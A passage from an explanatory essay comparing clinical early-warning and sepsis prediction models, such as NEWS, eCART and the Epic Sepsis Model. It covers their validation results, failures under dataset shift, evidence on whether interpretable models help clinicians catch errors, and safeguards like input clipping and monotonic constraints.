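When NEWS outperformed the Epic Deterioration Index at Yale, one fairly simple model was probably outperforming another. The Epic index is reportedly a form of logistic regression, although Epic has not published the study in which it developed the index. The version of eCART used at Yale consists of boosted trees, and Yale New Haven Health calls it the only one of the six to use advanced machine learning. The results therefore don't fit well into a general comparison of paper scores with artificial intelligence.

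Equally simple scores also differed in AUROC. NEWS and MEWS were 0.072 apart, slightly more than the 0.066 between eCART and NEWS. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reported an even wider range among five points-based scores in nearly 1.5 million hospital stays. In the study's Californian hospitals, the AUROC for death ranged from 0.73 for the Australian Between the Flags to 0.87 for NEWS.

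One of those five was SIRS, a count of up to four signs of inflammation, such as an abnormal temperature or pulse. It was designed to find infection, but NEWS ranked patients better even among those with a suspected infection. To catch about 87% of the patients who died, a hospital would have had to screen half of its patients using SIRS, but only 36% to 37% using NEWS. According to the CDC's *Sepsis Program Activities in Acute Care Hospitals*, 65% of US hospitals used automatic SIRS alerts to look for sepsis in 2022. A hospital that saw better results after replacing SIRS with a machine learning model might have gained much of the same improvement by switching to NEWS instead.

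eCART's lead may also come from its inputs. Two of its most heavily weighted inputs are the fastest breathing rate and the lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours, which none of the other five scores uses. Its most important input is how much extra oxygen a patient needs, which MEWS and the Rothman Index omit. Edelson and colleagues expect inputs that follow trends to reduce false alarms in patients whose readings are abnormal but stable, such as those with end-stage kidney disease. The Nottingham regression for respiratory patients used the same kind of information in a much simpler formula.

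Results from one of the seven hospitals bear more directly on graceful failure. Its patients were the oldest, with a median age of 73, and the most likely to need intensive care. Every score ranked them less well than it ranked patients across the whole system. The AUROC dropped least for MEWS, one of the simplest scores (0.02), and eCART, the most complex (0.03). It was 0.05 lower for NEWS and 0.08 lower for the Rothman and Epic indexes. This is still only a shift in the patient population, so the result doesn't show how well any of the scores would work for someone like the woman from the cold flat.

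### A regression that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases

The form of the first Epic Sepsis Model is better documented. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a penalised logistic regression that Epic released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour.

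Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

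Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that, according to Epic, the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which takes every threshold into account.

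The model failed on the ordinary mix of patients at a large hospital, so these results don't suggest that unusual physiology was the main problem. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a summary from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), points to the labels in the training data. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and had set its start at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Suppose a patient becomes septic at 8 a.m. and a doctor notices and intervenes at 2 p.m. Any model trained on such labels, including a deep network, would learn what a record looks like shortly before 2 p.m. and that the patient was fine at 8.

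### When a doctor's suspicion is an input

The regression also used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already recognised the infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the model depended on this, using 77,582 Michigan hospital stays. The analysis first included every score up to discharge, then only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, and finally only those from before staff ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

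A second penalised logistic regression, built for comparison, used information such as vital signs, nursing scores, age and past visits, but no orders from clinicians.

| Scores counted | Epic model, AUROC | Sepsis cases the Epic model flagged | Regression without orders, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | – |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 0.60 |
| Before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 0.51 |

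The same formula can look excellent or useless depending on which of its scores are included in the evaluation. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria, so most of the model's apparent performance came from scores produced after staff had already acted. The Epic model's result fell by 0.15 between the second and third rows, and the result for the regression without orders fell by 0.09. Both models are logistic regressions, so the difference is more likely due to their inputs than to their form.

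However, even the regression that left out the orders scored only 0.51 before the first order, too low for a useful early warning. Less information is available early in a stay, and the patients doctors have not yet recognised are probably the hardest to recognise. The method may also have made both models look worse than they were. It used each patient's highest score over the period counted, and someone who stays for days without sepsis has more chances to reach a high score than someone doctors treat within hours.

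Relying on doctors' suspicion is dangerous for unusual patients for the same reason as treating a missing blood test as a good sign. If the woman from the cold flat had sepsis and her doctors blamed the cold for her temperature, a model that had learned to predict sepsis from their orders would miss it too.

A reader who sees antibiotics in the list of inputs can spot this problem without data, which supports the idea that errors in simple models are easy to see. But the model was proprietary, so its simplicity could help only people who had access to the formula and thought to question it. The Michigan validation appeared three years after the model's release.

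### The successor

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 organisations still used the older regression model. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned the new model before the test. The table shows results for the new version, with the threshold in each system set to detect 60% of sepsis cases.

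| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with an alert who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The regression's AUROCs in the same four systems ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version, a more complex model, did better in every one. But Epic had also moved to a clinical definition of sepsis, responded to criticism of antibiotics as an input, and added local tuning. Any of these changes could account for part of the gain, and the study included no version in which only the model's form changed.

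The last row of the table covers patients excluded from the AUROC. When no blood count is available, the new model's scores are unreliable in the first hour, so Epic advises hospitals to ignore them, a cruder form of the abstention that some other sepsis systems apply to individual patients. The researchers therefore excluded everyone who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count. This group may include some of the patients who deteriorated fastest.

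The new definition has a limitation of its own, because it counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics as having sepsis. If a patient with atypical readings has sepsis that nobody treats, the study records that patient as free of sepsis and counts a low score as correct, so its results omit confident errors of this kind.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at three Boston-area hospitals without local tuning. The software ran silently, so its scores couldn't influence the staff. The AUROC was 0.86 when the researchers used one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. When the researchers assessed the scores hour by hour, as a doctor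 receives them, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each correct one. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for several hours, and simulating this lowered the AUROC to 0.53, possibly because an early false alarm silenced a later correct one.

Results by age, again with one score per stay, show how a good AUROC can hide missed patients.

| Age | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Cases flagged | Alerts among other patients |
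|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 0.8% |
| 34–69 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 8.9% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 32.2% |

Sepsis is rare in young adults, and the model missed 35 of the 54 cases. Young patients with sepsis mostly scored higher than other young people but below a threshold meant for all ages. A lower threshold for young patients would catch more cases without any change to the model. Tuttle and colleagues do not report how low the missed patients' scores were, so these patients may have scored just below the threshold rather than far below it.

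### When COVID-19 arrived

In early 2020, hospitals began to admit patients with Covid-19, an illness absent from every model's training data. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model before and after each hospital's first Covid-19 case.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
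|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Some of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. Even if none of the missing patients would have raised an alert, the usual 953 alerts among the 6,634 remaining patients would have been 14%, so the cancellations can explain less than half of the increase. The rest of the increase came from patients being more seriously ill, from the model making errors on the new disease, or from both. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so these causes can't be separated using the alert counts.

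Fever is a likely source of the model's errors on COVID-19 patients. *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, from Digital Health Insights, reports that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. For example, suppose that 30 of every 100 feverish patients used to have bacterial sepsis. If another 100 arrive with fevers caused by the virus alone, the share falls to 15%, but a model fitted to earlier patients still estimates 30%. Boosted trees or a deep network trained on the same patients would have learned the same link between fever and sepsis.

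The model's ranking of patients by risk seems to have held up better than its alert rate. Kamran and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it ranked patients with and without COVID-19 about equally well, despite a large difference in alerts. Similarly, many of the models followed over several years had stable discrimination while their calibration worsened. Recalibration might have helped, but a hospital would first have needed outcomes from enough patients with COVID-19.

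Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The excess would have been just as obvious if the alerts had come from a deep network. An equally large error in the other direction would have produced fewer alerts, and it is less clear that anyone would have complained.

NEWS2 has a weakness of that quieter kind because it adds 2 points for extra oxygen, whatever the amount. For example, a patient with COVID-19 pneumonia might have an oxygen saturation of 94% on 2 litres of oxygen a minute, a breathing rate of 22 breaths a minute and otherwise normal readings. The total on the standard scale is 5. If the patient's lungs get worse and staff have to give 15 litres a minute to keep the saturation at 94%, the total is still 5 unless the breathing rate or another reading changes.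 A doctor who looked only at the scores would think the patient was stable, even though the nurse who turned up the oxygen would know that the patient was worse.

This limit follows from the NEWS2 table and applies to any patient with failing lungs, but COVID-19 filled wards with many such patients at the same time. The table doesn't show how often the limit delayed their care. The Yale data cover the pandemic, but Edelson and colleagues do not report results for COVID-19 patients separately, so their figures don't show whether NEWS2, eCART or the Epic index performed best for those patients.

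### How treatment changes the results

A warning system can look less accurate than it is when staff act on its alerts. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would deteriorate without help. If staff prevent half of those deteriorations, researchers will record 10 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so a precision of 20% will look like 10%. Edelson and colleagues cite a small study at Stanford in which patients who crossed the Epic Deterioration Index's alert threshold appeared less likely to need emergency care than patients who did not. The alerts may have prompted staff to act, which could make the index look worse than useless even if its predictions were accurate.

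Alerts can also make a system look more accurate than it is. If an alert leads a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but the share of patients with sepsis did not change after the new model's introduction, which suggests that the effect was small. At Yale, staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores during the study, while the researchers calculated the others afterwards. The results were similar in hospitals that sent alerts to nurses' phones and hospitals that didn't, so the alerts probably don't explain how the scores ranked.

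Even without these effects, the products differ in their inputs, training patients, labels and thresholds, not only in the type of model. To isolate the effect of model type, a hospital would have to train a points-based score, a regression and a neural network on the same patients with the same inputs, then run all three on its wards without showing clinicians the results. None of the studies of commercial products did this.

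Studying the Yale patients whom the scores missed could reveal more about unusual physiology than any of the averages. Of the 16,693 patients who deteriorated, 2,638 never reached a NEWS of 5 beforehand, and 2,704 never reached the matching eCART threshold. The published results don't show how many patients were in both groups, how low their scores were or what their readings had in common. If the two scores missed mostly different people, a hospital could catch many of them by running both.

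## Whether people catch a simple model's mistakes more often

If simplicity helps only by making errors easier to see, its value depends on who checks the model and when. A developer can read the whole model before any hospital uses it. An auditor can review it later against a record of which predictions were right. A nurse or doctor sees one estimate for one patient, often with little time to question it. Evidence that developers catch more mistakes in a readable model therefore doesn't show that nurses and doctors do.

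### Reading a model before anyone uses it

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat at home. On one data set, neural networks ranked patients by risk of death much better than logistic regression did, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77. The project also tried a less accurate method that produced written rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

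The team took the rule to its doctors at the next meeting, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

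Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if treated at home, but only 5% die after intensive care. The records show only the 5% death rate. A model trained on them makes accurate predictions as long as care stays the same. If a hospital used those predictions to choose whom to send home, it would take away the treatment that had kept the risk low, and 15 more of every 100 asthma patients sent home would die.

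Testing the model on new patients wouldn't reveal the danger, because those with asthma would also have gone to intensive care. The asthma rule would make the model look more accurate, even at other hospitals that treated asthma the same way. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says such a model is a good one for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

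The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The developers knew how to remove it, for example by dropping asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive treatment, a network might have learned to predict lower risk for them. The project used readable models such as logistic regression instead. The regression contained the asthma error too, but a developer could correct it by changing one weight from negative to zero or positive.

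This is the strongest case for Rudin's view that interpretable models expose dangerous errors. A developer could have found the asthma error in a neural network by adding asthma to some patients' records and checking whether the estimated risk fell, but only if they had thought to test asthma. A readable model lists asthma among its terms, so a developer can notice the error without already suspecting it.

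This is still only one case, and nobody counted the errors the developers overlooked, though there were probably some. Caruana and colleagues later trained a new model on 9,847 of the project's patients, and it linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death. They suspect that early or intensive treatment explains both links. The original team had readable models to inspect but had not recognised either problem.

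The newer model is readable but not especially simple. It adds up a separate curve for each input and a small heat map for each of ten pairs of inputs, all built from many small decision trees. A person can look at each of its 56 parts separately, so the developers' advantage came from being able to read the model rather than from a short formula. The model also had the best AUROC of those compared on this data set, at 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

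Reading the curves also exposed a fault in the data. The curve for pulse had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded pulse of zero and none had one between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had entered zero for any pulse that was normal or unmeasured. If a hospital connected the model to its monitors, the model would receive ordinary pulses, such as 80, that never appeared in its training data.

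A correct weight can still have a surprising sign, because weights depend on which other inputs are in the model. Caruana and colleagues say only that the terms for lung disease and chest pain need further investigation. Someone has to know enough medicine to tell whether a weight reflects the condition itself or its treatment, and the records can't show the risk without treatment if hospitals always treated those patients.

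People are also less likely to catch a model's mistakes when it has many terms. The same researchers built a model of hospital readmission with 3,956 inputs, and concede that experts can't examine so many terms carefully. They suggest sorting terms by importance. If importance is measured by how much the AUROC drops without a term, one that affects only a handful of unusual patients will be near the bottom of the list, where experts are less likely to see it. They also suggest sorting by the largest effect a term can have on any patient, which would move such a term up the list. The 714-input regression that Pias and colleagues tested would have needed this kind of sorting, despite its simple form.

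### Reviewing a model later

An auditor can find strange inputs in a complicated model as well. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that Deasy and colleagues built to predict death in intensive care, using a very large number of variables without selecting them first. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. Such a visit probably reflects that staff and family already expect the patient to die, so the model could underestimate the risk for a dying patient who didn't want a priest.

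Someone had to look for the most influential inputs to discover this, but the model didn't have to be a short formula. This kind of error is also the easiest to recognise, because a priest's visit is obviously not physiology. An input that belongs in the model but has the wrong effect at one end of its range is harder to find in a ranking of influential inputs. Temperature, for example, would rank highly both in a good model and in the invented regression that lowered the estimate for the woman from the cold flat.

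*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a checklist for assessing explanations of medical models, recommends comparing the inputs that contributed most to correct predictions with those that contributed most to wrong ones, but warns that the two sets may overlap. In the invented regression, a slow pulse is one of the main reasons for both the correct low estimate for a healthy sleeper and the wrong low estimate for the woman. An auditor would have to compare the actual readings, and might have only one patient like her.

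Auditors with enough patient outcomes can find a model's mistakes without seeing its formula. The Michigan researchers measured how many sepsis cases the first Epic model missed, even though its weights weren't published. This method works just as well for a deep network, but it finds common failures more easily than rare ones. Being able to read a model is more useful for rare kinds of patients, because there may never be enough outcomes to count.

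### Pricing apartments with visible weights

A model's users, unlike its developers, must decide whether to believe a single estimate. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing a model's weights helps with that decision. They ran four experiments, with 1,250, 750, 1,000 and 800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression.

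In the first experiment, some participants saw the regression's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and the researchers chose apartments that the two-input and eight-input models priced the same after rounding, with one exception near the end. Any difference in behaviour on the other apartments therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. The experiment is an unusually clean test of visibility because even the "black box" was a simple regression.

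Participants saw ten ordinary apartments, then two unusual ones. The more unusual one had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. Participants who saw the model's weights corrected this price less than those who didn't. The second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

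Visible weights helped people predict the two-input model's output, and in the first experiment they made people slightly more confident in the model. But they didn't lead people to follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates. People who had no model made the best estimates for the apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which was a real apartment with a known price.

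In the third experiment, participants gave their own price before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer put them at a disadvantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they showed half the participants a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who saw the message corrected the model more, and visible weights no longer made a significant difference. Among those who didn't see it, people shown the weights again did worse. The researchers already knew which apartments were odd when they wrote the message, whereas a hospital would need software to recognise unfamiliar patients.

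It's unclear how far this applies to clinicians. The participants were laypeople earning between $1 and $2.50, and their mistakes harmed nobody. A doctor is far surer that a body temperature of 33°C is dangerous than most people are of what a third bathroom adds to the value of a small apartment. But a doctor also has more numbers to look at and less time. The order of the cases was realistic, since a strange patient usually arrives after many ordinary ones for whom the model worked well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that results might differ for experts, other kinds of model and other fields such as medicine.

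The experiment is at least good evidence against assuming that visible weights help users notice mistakes. It also shows that developers can use the weights in a way users may not. The researchers saw from the regression's weights that it would overvalue bathrooms, and they designed the odd apartments around that error. Participants who were shown the same weights were worse at spotting the error than participants who weren't.

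### Clinicians given wrong predictions

Designers of medical systems often hope that explanations will help doctors reject unsafe advice, as Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) note in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. The largest test of that hope covered here is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). In that study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were as causes.

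Each clinician first saw two cases without help, then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

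| Predictions shown | Accuracy without heat map | Accuracy with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| From the standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| From the biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions hurt clinicians' performance far more than the good ones helped it. Heat maps recovered about 2.3 percentage points of the loss, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The upper end of that interval would be a useful benefit, so the study doesn't rule one out. Even with heat maps, clinicians who saw biased predictions did clearly worse than they had with no model.

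A heat map of a deep network is a poor substitute for a model simple enough to read. For the model biased by age, the map highlighted signs such as low bone density, which is common in old people. A clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone and not lung, work out that bone density indicates age, and infer that the model was using age as a shortcut. A points-based score with the same bias would have a line reading "aged 80 or over: 3 points", which would be much easier to understand. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test such a score, so their result is evidence against heat maps but doesn't show whether clinicians would catch a readable model's mistakes more often.

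*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports an experiment that is closer to ward monitoring. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about every patient. The display always included vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, it added a predicted risk of an emergency, marks on the data that seemed relevant, both or neither.

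In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the three researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than without help, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. The percentages seem to measure changes in how well people separated emergencies from other cases. If the average concern without help were 7 for emergencies and 4 for other cases, a 100% loss would close the gap of 3, and a 120% loss would leave people slightly more concerned about the other cases than about the emergencies.

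Nurses without the model had easily judged some of the cases that misled participants. The marks on the data barely changed the results when a prediction was also present. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that this was true even when the marked data didn't support the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. This gives less reason to expect a doctor to overrule a low estimate for the woman from the cold flat because her temperature is on the same screen. However, nearly all the participants were students, and experienced nurses might stick to their own judgement more firmly.

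*How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions?* concludes, from observing doctors in a simulated intensive care unit, that they would stop most unsafe treatment suggestions. A suggested treatment may be easier to check than a risk estimate, because a doctor already has a good idea of a sensible dose, while few doctors have as firm an idea of whether a patient's risk is 1% or 10%.

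The most recent trial, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), deliberately focused on difficult patients. It began with a system that uses a transformer to find similar past patients and recommends the treatment after which the fewest of them died. On stored records, the system's choices looked better overall than the original doctors' choices, but that advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal results in at least five body systems or groups of tests.

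The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex cases and asked them to choose fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. Five specialists had already rated every option. Some physicians saw a single recommendation, some saw two or three options to consider, and others saw a list of options to avoid.

| Advice shown | Physicians who chose a best-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
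|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself. That comparison makes the advice look a little more useful than it was, because physicians without any help also beat the recommendation, and none of the three advice formats differed significantly from no advice. Physicians also didn't reliably recognise poor recommendations. A single recommendation made them more likely to choose exactly what the system proposed, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the proposal was poor. They avoided some of the damage by choosing a similar plan, for example by accepting the fluids and changing the drugs.

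More information didn't improve the physicians' decisions. This fits the apartment experiments, in which extra numbers seemed to draw attention away from the case. A few physicians found several conflicting options frustrating, while one wrote that a recommendation "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". Sivaraman and colleagues varied only the format of the advice, so their trial can't show whether physicians would have caught more errors from a model they could read.

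### A score's arithmetic on a busy ward

None of these experiments gave one group of clinicians a NEWS2 total and another group the same total with its parts. The likely benefit of seeing the parts is therefore an inference from how wards use the score and from the results above.

Seeing the parts of a score helps most when the total is too high, because a nurse can see which reading to check. Nurses seem to want this information. In *Perception of AI Symptom Models in Oncology Nursing*, one participant wanted to know what had triggered an alert and the patient's trend beforehand. The NEWS2 chart shows the trigger, and its earlier entries show the trend. Seeing the parts can also mislead, as it may have done in the Gwent case.

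A total that is too low is harder to catch, because it gives nobody a reason to check the parts. Software that explains its estimates may not help. Caruana and colleagues explained individual predictions by listing the six terms that raised each patient's risk most. The invented regression's errors for the woman from the cold flat all lower her estimate. A doctor who saw "temperature 33.0°C: lowers risk" would spot the mistake at once, but that line would be at the bottom of a list of what raises her risk, or missing from it.

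The same difficulty affects systems that explain only their alerts. COMPOSER, a sepsis warning system, showed nurses a risk score and the inputs that contributed most to it. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* reports that nurses dismissed only 5.9% of its alerts in five months. This shows that they accepted the alerts, and they may well have been right to, but not that they could tell right alerts from wrong ones. The figure also leaves out patients for whom no alert appeared.

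Staff have limited time to check a model's output. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a nurse in Nevada who was still listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with very low blood pressure when a sepsis flag appeared. The nurse in charge told him to move her to a room immediately. At the Yale hospitals, about one in ten readings at the lower NEWS threshold came before a death or a transfer to intensive care. At 106 seconds per reading, the median time Sivaraman's physicians took per case, staff would spend about 18 minutes for every correct alert. Reading seven rows of points takes less time than that, which is an advantage over a long explanation, but staff who know most alerts are false have little reason to read even seven rows.

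Simple scores may have another advantage, unrelated to explanation, when people calculate them by hand. A nurse who fills in NEWS2 on paper has to read the temperature of 33.0°C and look up its points before seeing the total. Software that calculates the score automatically removes that step, even though the formula is the same. In the apartment experiments, seeing the model's weights no longer put people at a disadvantage if they had committed to their own estimate first. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own prediction before showing them the model's, and a ward could do that with a deep network as easily as with NEWS2.

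## Whether limits and warnings can be added without simplifying the model

A hospital can guard against wrong estimates without relying on a nurse to notice them. Software can limit the readings a model receives, developers can limit how the model responds to them, and a separate check can withhold the estimate. If a deep network with these safeguards makes only small errors, or gives a warning before large ones, then a model doesn't need to be simple to fail gracefully.

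### Limits on the inputs

Clipping replaces any reading outside a chosen range with the nearest value inside it. This prevents corrupted records from causing extreme estimates, in a neural network as well as in a regression.

Clipping, which replaces out-of-range inputs with the nearest limit, can't correct a slope that has the wrong sign. Suppose software limits pulse to 50–150 and temperature to 35–41°C before running the invented ward regression that gave the woman from the cold flat a risk of 0.18%. Her pulse of 38 becomes 50 and her temperature of 33°C becomes 35°C, which raises her estimate to 0.58%, still far too low. In a model that handles cold correctly, the same limits introduce an error by giving a patient at 28°C the estimate for 35°C. A wider range would keep such readings but let more typing errors through.

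Some products discard impossible values instead. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes a boosted-tree model, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, that treats such values as missing and uses the patient's most recent earlier value. If a respiratory rate is mistyped as 160 breaths a minute, this works better than clipping it to 40, which could cause a false alarm. But if the limits are too narrow and the reading is real, a patient who has suddenly worsened gets an estimate based on their condition hours earlier.

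### Limits on direction

A monotonic constraint prevents the estimated risk from falling when a chosen reading gets worse and everything else stays the same. In a regression, the developer only has to rule out weights with the wrong sign. For a neural network, *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes a method that squares every weight. No weight can then be negative, so a rise in any input can't lower the output. Such a network can still approximate any rising curve, however irregular.

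Constraints are most useful where the data don't settle whether an input should raise or lower the prediction. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Doctors expect survival to stay level or fall as cancer stage rises. A neural network and a boosted-tree model trained on the same patients both violated this expectation, in very different ways. The researchers surveyed clinicians about which inputs should affect the prediction in a fixed direction, then constrained the boosted-tree model to follow their answers. It performed as well as before.

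The bladder cancer study described earlier, *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, also tested logistic regression and the EORTC risk tables that most clinicians use. It had 435 patients.

| Model | Tests in which worse disease lowered the risk | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no constraints | 47.5% | 0.718 |
| Boosted trees, seven constraints | 0% | 0.723 |
| Logistic regression | 41.1% | 0.713 |
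| EORTC risk tables | – | 0.628 |

The regression was nearly as unreliable as the unconstrained trees. Its weight for carcinoma in situ, an aggressive early form of the disease, had the wrong sign in all 50 training runs. Adding constraints to the trees removed every reversal. When the researchers left recruiting sites out of training, the constrained trees had an AUROC of 0.721, the same as the unconstrained trees.

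A constraint that stops a model from learning a wrong effect doesn't teach it the right one. In this trial, cancer returned in 45% of patients with the least advanced tumours and 28% of those with tumours one stage more advanced, probably because the second group received more intensive treatment. The constrained model couldn't learn that pattern, so it made almost no use of stage, which typically ranked 17th of its 18 inputs. The researchers consider this safer than a reversed effect, and they are probably right. But a patient with an advanced tumour who doesn't get the intensive treatment still gets an estimate that takes little account of stage.

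The constraint is most harmful when risk is U-shaped. If predicted risk could only rise with temperature, the model would be certain to underestimate the risk for the woman from the cold flat. A developer can avoid this by using separate inputs for high and low temperatures, as the Nottingham regression did, and allowing each input only to raise the risk.

*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) tested constrained models on artificially shifted data. Two unconstrained recurrent networks broke the direction rule more than 50,000 times each, mostly on inputs far from the training data, while the constrained models never did. Under one shift, the main performance measure fell by 0.039 for a constrained model, 0.054 for an LSTM and 0.116 for a simpler recurrent network. When the researchers tripled the inputs of a random share of cases, all the models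 got worse together.

Most constraints also allow the estimated risk to stay level as a measurement worsens. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, a 2026 study of school admissions, found that this can make a model brittle. When applicants' grades shifted, logistic regression held up but boosted trees with monotonic constraints did not. The regression's estimate changes with every step in grade, but the trees can give neighbouring grades the same estimate. On a ward, constrained trees might likewise fail to distinguish a bad blood result from a much worse one if few training patients had either.

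### One curve for each input

An additive model replaces each of a regression's fixed weights with a curve. In symbols, ln(p/(1−p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where each f can have any shape. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* builds such curves from boosted decision trees and recommends them for predicting clinical risk, partly because a developer can read and edit each one separately.

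Fitting a curve to each measurement prevents the error that a straight line makes when risk is U-shaped. Suppose the curves for the woman from the cold flat add 1.2 to the log-odds for her temperature, 0.8 for her pulse and 0.1 for her breathing. Her estimate then rises from the same starting 5% to 30%. Curves built from trees also limit how much a typing error can add to the log-odds, as other tree-based models do.

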